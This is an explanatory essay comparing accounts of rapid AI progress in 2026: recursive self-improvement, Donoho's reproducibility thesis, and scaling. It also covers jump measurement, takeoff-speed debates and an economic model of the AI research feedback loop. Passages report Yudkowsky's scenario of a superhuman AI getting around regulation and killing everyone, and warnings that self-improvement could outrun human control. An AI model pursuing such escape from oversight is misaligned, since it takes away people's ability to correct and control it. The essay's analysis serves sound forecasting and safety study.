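# Is fast AI progress a singularity or a change in how research is done?

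## Two explanations for the speed of AI progress

Between March and September 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that people solve without instructions, rose from 0.37% to 62.7%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported the March score, achieved by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the September one. One explanation for a rise like this is that AI has begun to improve AI and is approaching a singularity, where progress becomes so fast that past trends no longer describe it. The statistician David Donoho argues instead that AI researchers changed the way they work, and now share data, code and scored contests so freely that each of them can build on everyone else's results almost at once. A plainer explanation is that companies built bigger models and ran them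 on more computers.

### Models, training and benchmarks

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To set them during training, a computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the correct one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. A typical language model needs about six FLOP per parameter per fragment of training text, so doubling both the number of parameters and the amount of text quadruples the compute.

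A model learns from the examples in its training set. It can do well on those by memorising them, so researchers keep back a separate test set and score the model on that. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For each level of ARC-AGI-3, as The Decoder explained, the organisers divide the number of actions that the second-best of ten first-time human players needed by the number the model needed, then square the result, with a maximum score of 1. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1% for that level, not 10%. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% is therefore not the share of games it finished. Organisers usually publish the scores in a public ranking, or leaderboard.

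A frontier laboratory is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable current models. These companies mostly sell access to their best models and keep the parameters private. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer may still withhold the training data and code, in which case outsiders cannot repeat the training.

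### AI that builds AI

The singularity account goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine better than people at all such work would therefore design even better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The technologist Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in 2005 in *The Singularity Is Near*. He drew a chart on which the time between notable events shrinks towards zero, and he tied his forecast to the growth of computing power. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, quotes Good's argument and reproduces Kurzweil's chart, mostly to disagree with both men.

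By 2026 the head of a frontier laboratory was saying that Good's loop was starting. In June, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reported that Anthropic wanted AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their own successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated a drastic speed-up to roughly that summer and attributed it primarily to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement and wrote that it was "starting to happen" across the industry.

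*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both backed Amodei the same day. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply fully endorsed his plan. Their agreement about what to do also doesn't confirm what caused the speed-up. Amodei is well placed to comment on the cause because he can see work inside Anthropic that outsiders can't, but that also makes his claim hard for anyone else to check.

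### Research that anyone can rerun

Donoho, who teaches at Stanford, thinks "AI Singularity" is the wrong name for a real change over the last decade in how research is done. He says three practices matured together: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun immediately, and setting challenge problems, in which competitors work on a common dataset and are ranked publicly. The field he calls empirical machine learning adopted all three, so its researchers can run an experiment, or a modified version of it, within minutes of hearing about the result. Donoho calls this frictionless reproducibility. It lets researchers build on one another's gains, which raises scores on the challenge problems.

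Donoho thinks that if deep learning, the training of models with many layers, had not taken off in 2012, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had not caught on in 2017, other methods would have filled the same roles. He assumes the same research practices and comparable investment. By his own description, that investment ran to thousands of highly paid hires and billions of dollars' worth of computing, so progress still depends on money and machines even in the thought experiment he uses to play down particular inventions.

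Donoho wrote the article for a session on the next fifty years of data science at the 2023 Joint Statistical Meetings, and posted it that October. The journal version, Donoho's *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2024 with 16 discussions by other researchers, and his *Rejoinder to Discussion of "Data Science at the Singularity"* followed in July. The statistician Andrew Gelman, one of the sixteen, lists them all in a blog post, *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*. The titles give some idea of the range of responses. Matan Gavish, a collaborator of Donoho's, wrote "A Familiar, Invisible Engine Is Driving the AI Revolution"; Lorena Barba replied that the path to frictionless reproducibility "Is Still Under Construction"; and Terrence Sejnowski called his piece *Data Science Is an Ecosystem* (2024).

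Gelman found the basic claim sensible: researchers can move forward more easily when they can repeat an analysis at the press of a button. But a commenter on his post called Donoho's optimism naive. The commenter pointed out that owners of medical and educational data face rules against sharing it, and that companies will keep code secret whenever they expect to profit from it.

Donoho anticipated this objection, which applies directly to the frontier laboratories. He complained in 2023 that the large companies, except Meta, often shared neither data nor models, so outsiders often couldn't reproduce their work. He answered that open research had created the conditions for their success, that their retreat into secrecy was probably temporary, and that a worldwide community working in the open would narrow the gap. Someone could accept the historical claim about open research but doubt the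 two forecasts that follow it.

### Bigger models, more computers

Donoho spends more effort attacking the view that scale explains the gains than attacking Good's account. He calls this view "brutal scaling" and associates it with "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. The essay argued that general methods that use ever more computation beat methods built on researchers' clever ideas. Donoho concedes that scaling worked, and he estimates that the big companies' models grew by factors of hundreds of thousands or even millions over the decade. But he calls scaling a speculative bet that succeeded by luck, and says companies can't repeat it because costs can't rise another hundredfold or thousandfold.

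This stems from what he describes as a terrible exchange rate. As developers add resources, a model's error falls as a power law with an exponent close to zero or, at worst, only logarithmically. If the error is proportional to N^(−a), where N is the amount of resources and a is 0.05 for illustration, ten times the resources still leave 10^(−0.05), or about 89%, of the error. To halve the error, a developer needs 2^20, or about a million, times the resources.

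That is a reason to doubt that scaling can go on indefinitely, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it produced the past decade's gains. By Donoho's own figures, some models grew about a millionfold, and growth that large would bring some improvement even if performance rose very little with each increase in scale. Scale and a singularity are also compatible. Kurzweil's forecast rested on cheaper and more plentiful computing, and a laboratory head can consistently believe that scale brought AI to the point where it could help build its successor.

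### Four questions that people run together

In his statement about the summer of 2026, Amodei claims that AI is advancing fast, that the rate went up recently, and that AI's own work on AI is the main reason. He then warns that the process could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. These claims answer four different questions, and someone can be right about one and wrong about another. The questions are how fast progress is, whether its rate changed suddenly, what caused it, and whether a feedback loop will take over.

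Even the speed of progress is hard to measure. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official ARC-AGI-3 score of 7.8%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI then reported 38.3% for the same model after turning on two settings in its own service, without any retraining. One setting kept the model's reasoning from step to step, whereas the official test discarded it after each action. The other summarised old material instead of cutting it off. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such settings as fair so long as they are general-purpose, open to all customers and reported along with the cost. A score therefore measures a model together with its harness, the software around it during the test. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist whose remarks Gelman reprinted, worried more broadly that it can be hard to tell from published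 results how much of the field's success is fitted to its standard benchmarks. She had just seen a graph on which models' resistance to deliberately altered inputs had barely improved in seven or eight years.

Whether the rate of progress changed is a separate question, and answering it requires a longer record. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.37% to 7.8%, then 30.2%, then 62.7%, within about six months. That is very fast, but the benchmark was new in March, so there is no earlier rate to compare it with. Without one, the scores can't show a jump, meaning a single advance worth many years of progress at the old pace.

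Causes are even harder to establish, as the third of those scores illustrates. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raised the possibility that Anthropic, which developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public, had trained it on similar puzzles without using the actual test. Guanghan Ning keeps a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 improved on Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8 by much less on it than on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than the older model on a game that combined its rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought the pattern fitted training on that genre of puzzle, though his test can't show how Anthropic trained the model.

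If that suspicion is right, the gain looks a bit like Donoho's mechanism inside a closed company, since the developer had a public target with a public score to aim at. The gain would also be weaker evidence of general ability. We can't tell from either reading whether AI systems did the research that produced Opus 5.

The feedback loop is a question about the future, and even Amodei writes conditionally that self-improvement "could" outrun control if left unchecked. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed speed limits to prevent *full* recursive self-improvement, which presupposes that it hasn't arrived. Donoho had also considered the loop, in his reply to Good. He wrote that once workflows are public, software can vary them automatically and keep whatever scores best, and he allowed that the past decade's steep gains might approximate a takeoff of sorts.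 But he expected only small improvements from such a search, which would use up the value in each idea that people supplied and then need another. How far the loop can go therefore depends on whether AI systems can supply the ideas as well.

### Donoho's own singularity

Donoho thinks there has been an abrupt change. He considers calling it an "inflection" instead of a "singularity" but decides against it, because performance in machine learning seems to him to show a rupture between the 2000s and the 2010s. He calls the change a reproducibility singularity and takes his test for it from Kurzweil's chart, on which a singularity arrives when the time between notable events reaches zero. He adds that a singularity in mathematics need not blow up and can simply be a noticeable break in behaviour.

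Donoho's use of the test shifts from the human effort of repeating someone else's result to the time a field takes to adopt a new method. In his account, both fall to zero. His example is Seurat, a software package for analysing gene activity in single cells, which a collaborator of his regarded as an untested novelty at one meeting and as compulsory a few meetings later. But quick copying does not imply quick discovery, because a field could adopt every new method overnight and still wait years for the next one worth adopting. Donoho is also unsure when the singularity happens. He proposes at one point that it has come, writes in his conclusion that some fields are approaching it, and elsewhere places it in the future, when programs can routinely take a published study, swap one method for another and recompute the results.

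Amodei and Donoho both expect a sharp break in the record of progress, though in different decades, so a break would not by itself favour Amodei over Donoho. They disagree much more about what drives the progress, and their explanations lead to different predictions that could be checked. If open exchange drives it, the rest of the field should catch up with a laboratory that stops sharing, as Donoho predicted in 2023. If AI systems are speeding up the laboratories that own them, a company could pull further ahead without sharing anything.

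## What counts as a singularity, a jump or a gradual change

People have used "singularity" for several kinds of break in the record of progress. The usual starting point is a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote in 1958 that he recalled von Neumann saying technology was advancing ever faster and seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs couldn't go on as before.

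In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted von Neumann's remark and noted that von Neumann was apparently still thinking of ordinary progress. By "singularity", Vinge meant the creation of an intelligence greater than ours. He thought it could come from computers, networks, people closely linked to machines or biological changes to the brain, and he said he'd be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected that without superhuman intelligence there would be a glut of technical riches but no singularity.

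An event can fit one of these meanings without fitting the other. Vinge would call it the singularity if a machine overtook people, even if every measured trend stayed smooth. An enormous speed-up in technology without any such machine would fit von Neumann's remark but not Vinge's definition.

Donoho takes his test for a singularity, the time between notable events, from Kurzweil's 2005 book. The book also contains a test based on when machines first do more computation than living brains. Donoho prefers the time between events because he thinks people can observe it directly.

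### Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and a bend

Suppose x is a quantity and t is time in years. In exponential growth, dx/dt = kx, so x grows by the same percentage every year and always takes the same time to double. If k is 0.1, that time is about 6.9 years. x eventually becomes very large, but it is finite at every date, and no date on the curve is special.

In hyperbolic growth, dx/dt = kx^(1+e), where e is a positive constant, not the base of natural logarithms. The percentage growth rate rises as x rises. Dividing both sides by x^(1+e) and integrating gives x^(−e) = x0^(−e) − ekt, where x0 is the starting value. The right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t = 1/(e k x0^e). Since x^(−e) is zero only when x is infinite, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

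With e = 1, k = 0.1 and x0 = 1, that date is year 10. The first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, and infinitely many doublings occur before year 10. A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research might produce such growth.

A bend is an exponential whose growth rate, k, changes once. The table compares the three curves, using a bend that switches from k = 0.1 to k = 0.3 in year 5.

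| Year | Exponential | Bend | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 5 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 7.4 | infinite |

For the first eight years, the bend stays within about 20% of the hyperbola, so someone with noisy measurements in year 8 could easily mistake one for the other. Two years later the hyperbola reaches infinity, while the bend keeps growing at its new rate.

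Nothing physical becomes infinite, so any real trend that follows a hyperbola has to leave it before the date when the curve reaches infinity. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives an example from shipbuilding. The size of the Royal Navy's largest warships grew roughly along a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Her data stop around then, but her impression is that not much happened for a while afterwards.

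World output over the past 10,000 years also fits a hyperbola. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that one can call this growth continuous, because it follows a single curve, or discontinuous, because the industrial revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia.

### How large a step has to be

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched the history of technology for sudden advances. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) measures the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. It divides the gain since the last data point by the earlier yearly rate, then subtracts the years that passed. If the last figure was 600 five years ago, the trend was 2 units a year, and a new invention reaches 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the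 five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years.

AI Impacts (2019) measures a jump by how many years the progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that actually passed. Catching up with the earlier trend therefore doesn't count. If nothing improves for a century and then all of the expected progress arrives at once, the jump is zero. The group calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. The researcher also decides whether to treat the earlier trend as a straight line, an exponential or something else.

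Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, 20 had a substantial jump and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events account for all the large, robust jumps, including the first pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons. Neither of the AI trends in the set, image recognition and computer chess, had a jump of ten years or more.

AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 12 in 38 is closer to an upper limit than to a typical frequency. Even in this sample, the average trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the group calls the base rate for technology in general extremely low and says no argument has convinced it to expect a higher rate for AI, though it considers the question open.

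Whether several of the cases count as jumps depends heavily on what one measures. The 1858 telegraph cable carried a 98-word message across the Atlantic in 16 hours, when ships took more than a week. That was a large jump for short messages, but Grace calculates that a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, is a case of steady progress producing a jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average for an ocean liner in 1909. With enough range to cross the Atlantic, it would have beaten the shipping trend by about six years, too little to count as a jump. Aeroplanes got faster for another sixteen years before one had that range, and that one flew about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

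A jump can also be the start of faster progress. In 1987 physicists found a material that superconducts, or loses all electrical resistance, at a much higher temperature than any known before. AI Impacts counts this as a 140-year jump. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, so the faster rate mattered at least as much as the jump itself. The printing press also sped up growth, cutting the doubling time for book production in Western Europe from 104 years to 43.

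The measured size of a jump can depend heavily on the shape assumed for the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a mid-nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but Grace puts it 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic trend that the warships followed.

### The nuclear case

Nuclear weapons are the most commonly cited example of a jump. For about a thousand years, explosives had ranged from roughly half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress on the earlier trend if that trend was exponential, and more than 3,000 years if it was linear.

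There is no clear sign that nuclear weapons at first delivered more explosive power per dollar than conventional explosives. In 2014 dollars, an additional nuclear bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while ordinary TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Including the cost of the whole project raises the figure for the bombs to about $111,000. The comparison is rough because the TNT price covers only the explosive and not a finished bomb.

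AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be more gradual on the measures people care about most, because they search hardest for improvements there and usually find many small ones. Most buyers care more about explosive power per dollar than per kilogram. AI could likewise make a sudden gain on one test while what customers can do for their money improves gradually.

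Spending also complicates the case of nuclear weapons. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, physicists mostly began to think the weapons were plausible in about 1939, and within a few years the United States had spent the equivalent of roughly 1% of its 1943 GDP on them. The jump in power came from the physics, since nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, but the prospect of such a large gain may have attracted the money.

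### The same scores on different scales

Suppose a benchmark score rises by 2 points a year for ten years and then by 20 points in one year. The 20-point rise equals ten years of earlier progress but took one year, so by AI Impacts' measure it is a nine-year jump, just short of "substantial".

That calculation assumes that every percentage point is worth the same. On a logarithmic scale, equal steps are equal ratios, so going from 10% to 20% counts as much as going from 30% to 60%. A log-odds scale uses the logarithm of the odds, which are the number of right answers for each wrong one. A score of 75% gives odds of 3, and a score of 95% gives odds of 19. On this scale the last few points before 100% count for a lot, which makes sense if the remaining questions are the hardest.

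The table gives the size of the final jump, in years, for two systems that each gain 2 points a year and then 20.

| Score at the start, after 10 years and after 11 | Raw points | Logarithm | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 50% | 9 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| 55%, 75%, 95% | 9 | 6.6 | 19.6 |

In the second row, the log-odds scale turns a step that fell just short of the threshold into a jump of nearly twenty years. It is hard to tell from the first ten years of data which scale is right, because between 55% and 75% a straight line on either of the other two scales stays within one point of a straight line in raw scores, which is less than the noise in many tests. The analyst has to choose a scale for some other reason, ideally before seeing the final score.

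We also can't tell from the eleventh year alone whether the score jumped or its rate of growth changed. It jumped if it then goes back to gaining 2 points a year from its new level, and the rate changed if it keeps gaining 20. If the system has already reached 95%, its score can't rise enough afterward to show which happened.

### Slow and hard takeoff

Arguments about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, have the same problem with definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. In AI Impacts' summary, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. But people rarely say exactly what has to happen for a takeoff to be complete.

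In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test for a slow takeoff. World output must double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and over a complete eight-year period before it first doubles within two. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, more than six times the 3% that Christiano gives for ordinary growth.

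So a "slow" takeoff is still extremely fast by ordinary standards. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that the word makes readers expect a long wait, when Christiano means smooth progress that could well reach the same point sooner.

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would already transform the economy, so growth would pick up before the better one arrived.

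*A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through an example in which AI can replace any human worker and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people do to producing three times as much. Four years before the start of that year, AI was producing about 1% of what people did, so AI alone roughly doubled total output over those four years, and ordinary growth brings the increase to more than a full doubling. The takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's test, though only just. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces half as much as people do. Total output has then grown by only about half in the previous four years, or somewhat more with ordinary growth, so the takeoff is fast. In both cases, AI output grows exponentially throughout and no invention is a jump.

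Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued for a "hard takeoff" in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He expected a sudden rise in the ability of one AI system, over weeks or hours instead of years or decades. He has used nuclear physics as an analogy. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that he means the moment when a single pile of nuclear fuel passes a critical size and quickly goes from almost inert to extremely reactive, not the leap in explosive power.

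In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky predicted that the economy would grow by about 5% a year, never doubling within four years, until a superhuman AI abruptly killed everyone. He argued that regulation and reluctance would keep most useful AI out of the economy until some system was powerful enough to get around them. For example, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time. He also argued that an AI with 95% of the final design would have far less than 95% of the effect, just as chimpanzees have most of our brain machinery but can't build nuclear plants.

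If Yudkowsky is right about the barriers, AI could improve quite smoothly inside the laboratories and world output could still fail Christiano's test. Normal growth figures therefore can't reassure anyone who shares Yudkowsky's view, because he expects them right up to the end. Christiano isn't certain that takeoff will be slow. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

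### Kurzweil's chart and Donoho's test

Kurzweil's chart of the shrinking gaps between notable events covers a much longer period, from the beginnings of life to the computer. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* identifies the pattern as a hyperbola. If each gap is a fixed share of the time left before some final date, the number of events per year (1 divided by the gap in years) goes to infinity at that date. The article associates the idea with a date around 2045, though Donoho gives Kurzweil's forecast as around 2030.

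The critics mostly attack the list of events. Donoho reports in a note that Michael Feldman thought the choice of events was arbitrary and perhaps biased towards the conclusion. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had already asked whether such trends only connect arbitrarily chosen milestones (Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*). Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) points out that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. If the line were extended to the month before the article, major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart.

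A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), goes further and argues that list makers produce the acceleration themselves by ending their lists at the present. Suppose someone picks one event from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps between them are 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, whatever the events are. A scholar in the year 1000 who chose events the same way would have found history accelerating towards the year 1000.

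The physicist Theodore Modis, who compiled lists that Kurzweil used, doesn't accept the forecast. Modis calculated that the pattern required more milestones in 2025 than in the whole of the twentieth century. He thought an S-curve, on which change speeds up and then slows down, might fit better. These objections make the chart very weak evidence for any particular date. They don't prove that progress isn't accelerating, and world output clearly did accelerate over the long run.

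Donoho takes over the test anyway, while rejecting most of what Kurzweil builds on it. His example of a mathematical singularity that doesn't blow up is the function sgn(x − s)·|x − s|^α, where sgn is −1 below the point s and +1 above it. If α is 0, the function steps from −1 to +1 at s. If α is 1/2, it passes through zero there but is infinitely steep. Neither goes to infinity. (If α is 1 it is just a straight line, so not every value of α gives a break.)

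By that standard, a jump is a singularity, and so is a bend, where the slope changes abruptly. Donoho's claim is therefore much easier to satisfy than Vinge's. The standard also fits badly with the test Donoho borrows, because if the time between notable events reached zero, there would be infinitely many events a year, which is a blow-up rather than a jump or a bend.

The change Donoho describes is less extreme. If reproducing a result used to take a month and now takes ten minutes, it has become about 4,300 times faster, which is enormous but finite. Removing this friction could permanently raise the rate of progress, but only once, since any further improvement could save at most ten minutes per result.

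In 1993, Vinge similarly observed that radical ideas, which once took decades to reach the wider culture, seemed to take about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. He called this a symptom of the approaching singularity, whereas Donoho considers faster spreading a large part of the singularity itself.

Feldman's objection does little to weaken Donoho's claim about reproducing results, because that claim can be tested without deciding which events in history are notable. Anyone could draw random samples of papers from 2005 and 2025, try to reproduce their results, and record how long each one took. Donoho offers experience and examples instead of such a sample.

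Donoho's claim about how quickly fields adopt new methods is more open to selection bias, because measuring it means choosing methods that became dominant. His main example is Seurat, the gene-analysis package. He says that many competing packages were available and that he thinks Seurat spread because it was the easiest to reuse. Looking only at the package that became dominant makes adoption seem faster than it usually is.

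Lists of winning methods share the problem the blog post found in lists of milestones. A method from 2000 can appear on such a list today even if it took fifteen years to win, but a method from 2020 can appear only if it won within about six. The average adoption time will therefore seem to fall towards the present even if adoption has not sped up. To avoid this, a researcher would have to start with all the methods released in a given year, including the failures, follow them for a fixed number of years, and then do the same for a later year.

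## The argument that AI research will speed itself up

Progress follows a hyperbola only if each gain brings the next one sooner. AI might progress this way because of Good's loop, in which machines design better machines. Good wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote this line but disagree that an explosion is certain. They argue that even if machines took over all of AI research, progress could slow down because ideas get harder to find or because the work needs something besides intelligence.

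In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sets out the argument in steps. He argues that, unless something intervenes, people will build AI as intelligent as themselves, which will lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and eventually to AI as far above us in intelligence as we are above mice. The argument assumes that people will build the first human-level AI by a method that someone can keep improving, as a programmer can improve a program, and that a gain in intelligence will bring a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligence.

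Suppose each machine designs a successor 10% better than itself. After 50 generations, the last machine is about 117 times as good as the first. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, no machine in the series is as much as 22% better than the first. Chalmers's steps also don't specify how long each generation takes, which matters a great deal for whether progress will break away from past trends.

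AI research can speed itself up rapidly only if AI can do the research and extra research keeps producing enough progress. Computing power, experiments and real-world data must also not limit the pace too much. For the speed-up to matter outside the laboratory, the gains must carry over to other abilities and to the economy.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent defence of the argument. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic. They concentrate on software because a laboratory can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas new chips and data centres take years. They define an intelligence explosion as AI squeezing years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for abilities that become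 infinite in finite time, and call progress that keeps speeding up without more people or computers "self-sustaining acceleration".

### Whether AI can do the research

If models became as good as expert researchers, a company could run a great many of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computers to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. The 20 million figure could be ten times too high or too low.

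The estimate assumes that an expert-level model would cost no more to run than today's models, and that the company would use all its capacity for research and none for customers. It doesn't show that such a model is near. By Anthropic's own measurements, Claude did 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision. However, Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

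The tasks that only people can do limit how much AI can speed up research. If people must still do a tenth of the work, and nothing else can replace that tenth, even infinitely fast AI makes the whole process only ten times as fast. If they must do a hundredth, the limit is a hundred times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as both letting a company get more AI research out of each computer and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. Extra copies of a model can't do those tasks, so a company needs more capable models as well as cheaper ones.

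A loop can still take off before AI does everything if the share of work left to humans shrinks fast enough. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Forethought researcher Tom Davidson and three economists in which this happens if AI also takes over hardware research quickly. Nobody has good data on which tasks AI will be slowest to take over.

### A model of the feedback loop

Suppose AI can do all of the research. Economists have a standard model of how research effort turns into progress:

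dA/dt = c L^a A^b

Here A is software efficiency, or how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing. L is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and c is a constant. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If a is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. If b is 1, a fixed number of researchers can improve A by the same percentage every year. If b is below 1, the percentage falls as A rises, because researchers have already found the easier ideas.

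While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does it, L grows with A, because a company that makes its models twice as efficient to run can run twice as many on the same computers. Putting L = kA into the equation, where k is another constant, gives

dA/dt = c k^a A^(a+b)

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of c k^a A^(a+b−1). If a + b is more than 1, this rate rises as A rises, and growth is hyperbolic. If a + b is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If a + b is less than 1, A keeps growing but by a smaller percentage each year.

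When b is below 1, the condition a + b > 1 is the same as a > 1 − b, or r > 1, where r = a/(1 − b) is the return to research effort. If r is 1.2, doubling research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^1.2, or about 2.3, in the long run.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−a−b) times as long as the last. The table uses a = 1 and a first doubling time of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues' starting figure.

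| r | b | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 1.19 | 111 months |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 45 months |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 28 months |

The difference between an r of 1.2 and an r of 0.8 is large over ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, but much smaller at the start. The first three doublings take 12 months if r is 1.2 and 16 months if r is 0.8, so people living through the first year of full automation might not know whether progress would keep speeding up or slow down.

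Chan and colleagues use averages from three areas of AI, a = 1.40 and b = −0.01, which give an r of about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as now, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes five weeks.

That date depends heavily on a. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with other evidence. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites an analysis of many earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort, perhaps because researchers get in one another's way. If r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months when a is 1 and about 44 months when a is 0.5.

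The model also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that with infinitely many researchers, the model gives infinite progress almost immediately, even though some discoveries have to come one after another. Economists developed the model for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, not by orders of magnitude in a few years.

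### Whether ideas get harder to find too quickly

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that diminishing returns make sustained acceleration unlikely. The best-known evidence comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

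This shows that b is below 1 for chips, but not that r is. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times, which puts r near 5. Chan and colleagues caution that Bloom measures effort by spending, which includes equipment, so the return to people alone is lower. Still, ideas can get much harder to find while the return to research stays above 1. Denser chips contribute little to designing the next ones, which is why chip progress didn't explode.

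Thorstad has another argument, which the chip figures don't affect. Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only roughly linear gains in performance, for example in chess and Go. If software efficiency works the same way, A could grow enormously while AI becomes only moderately better at research.

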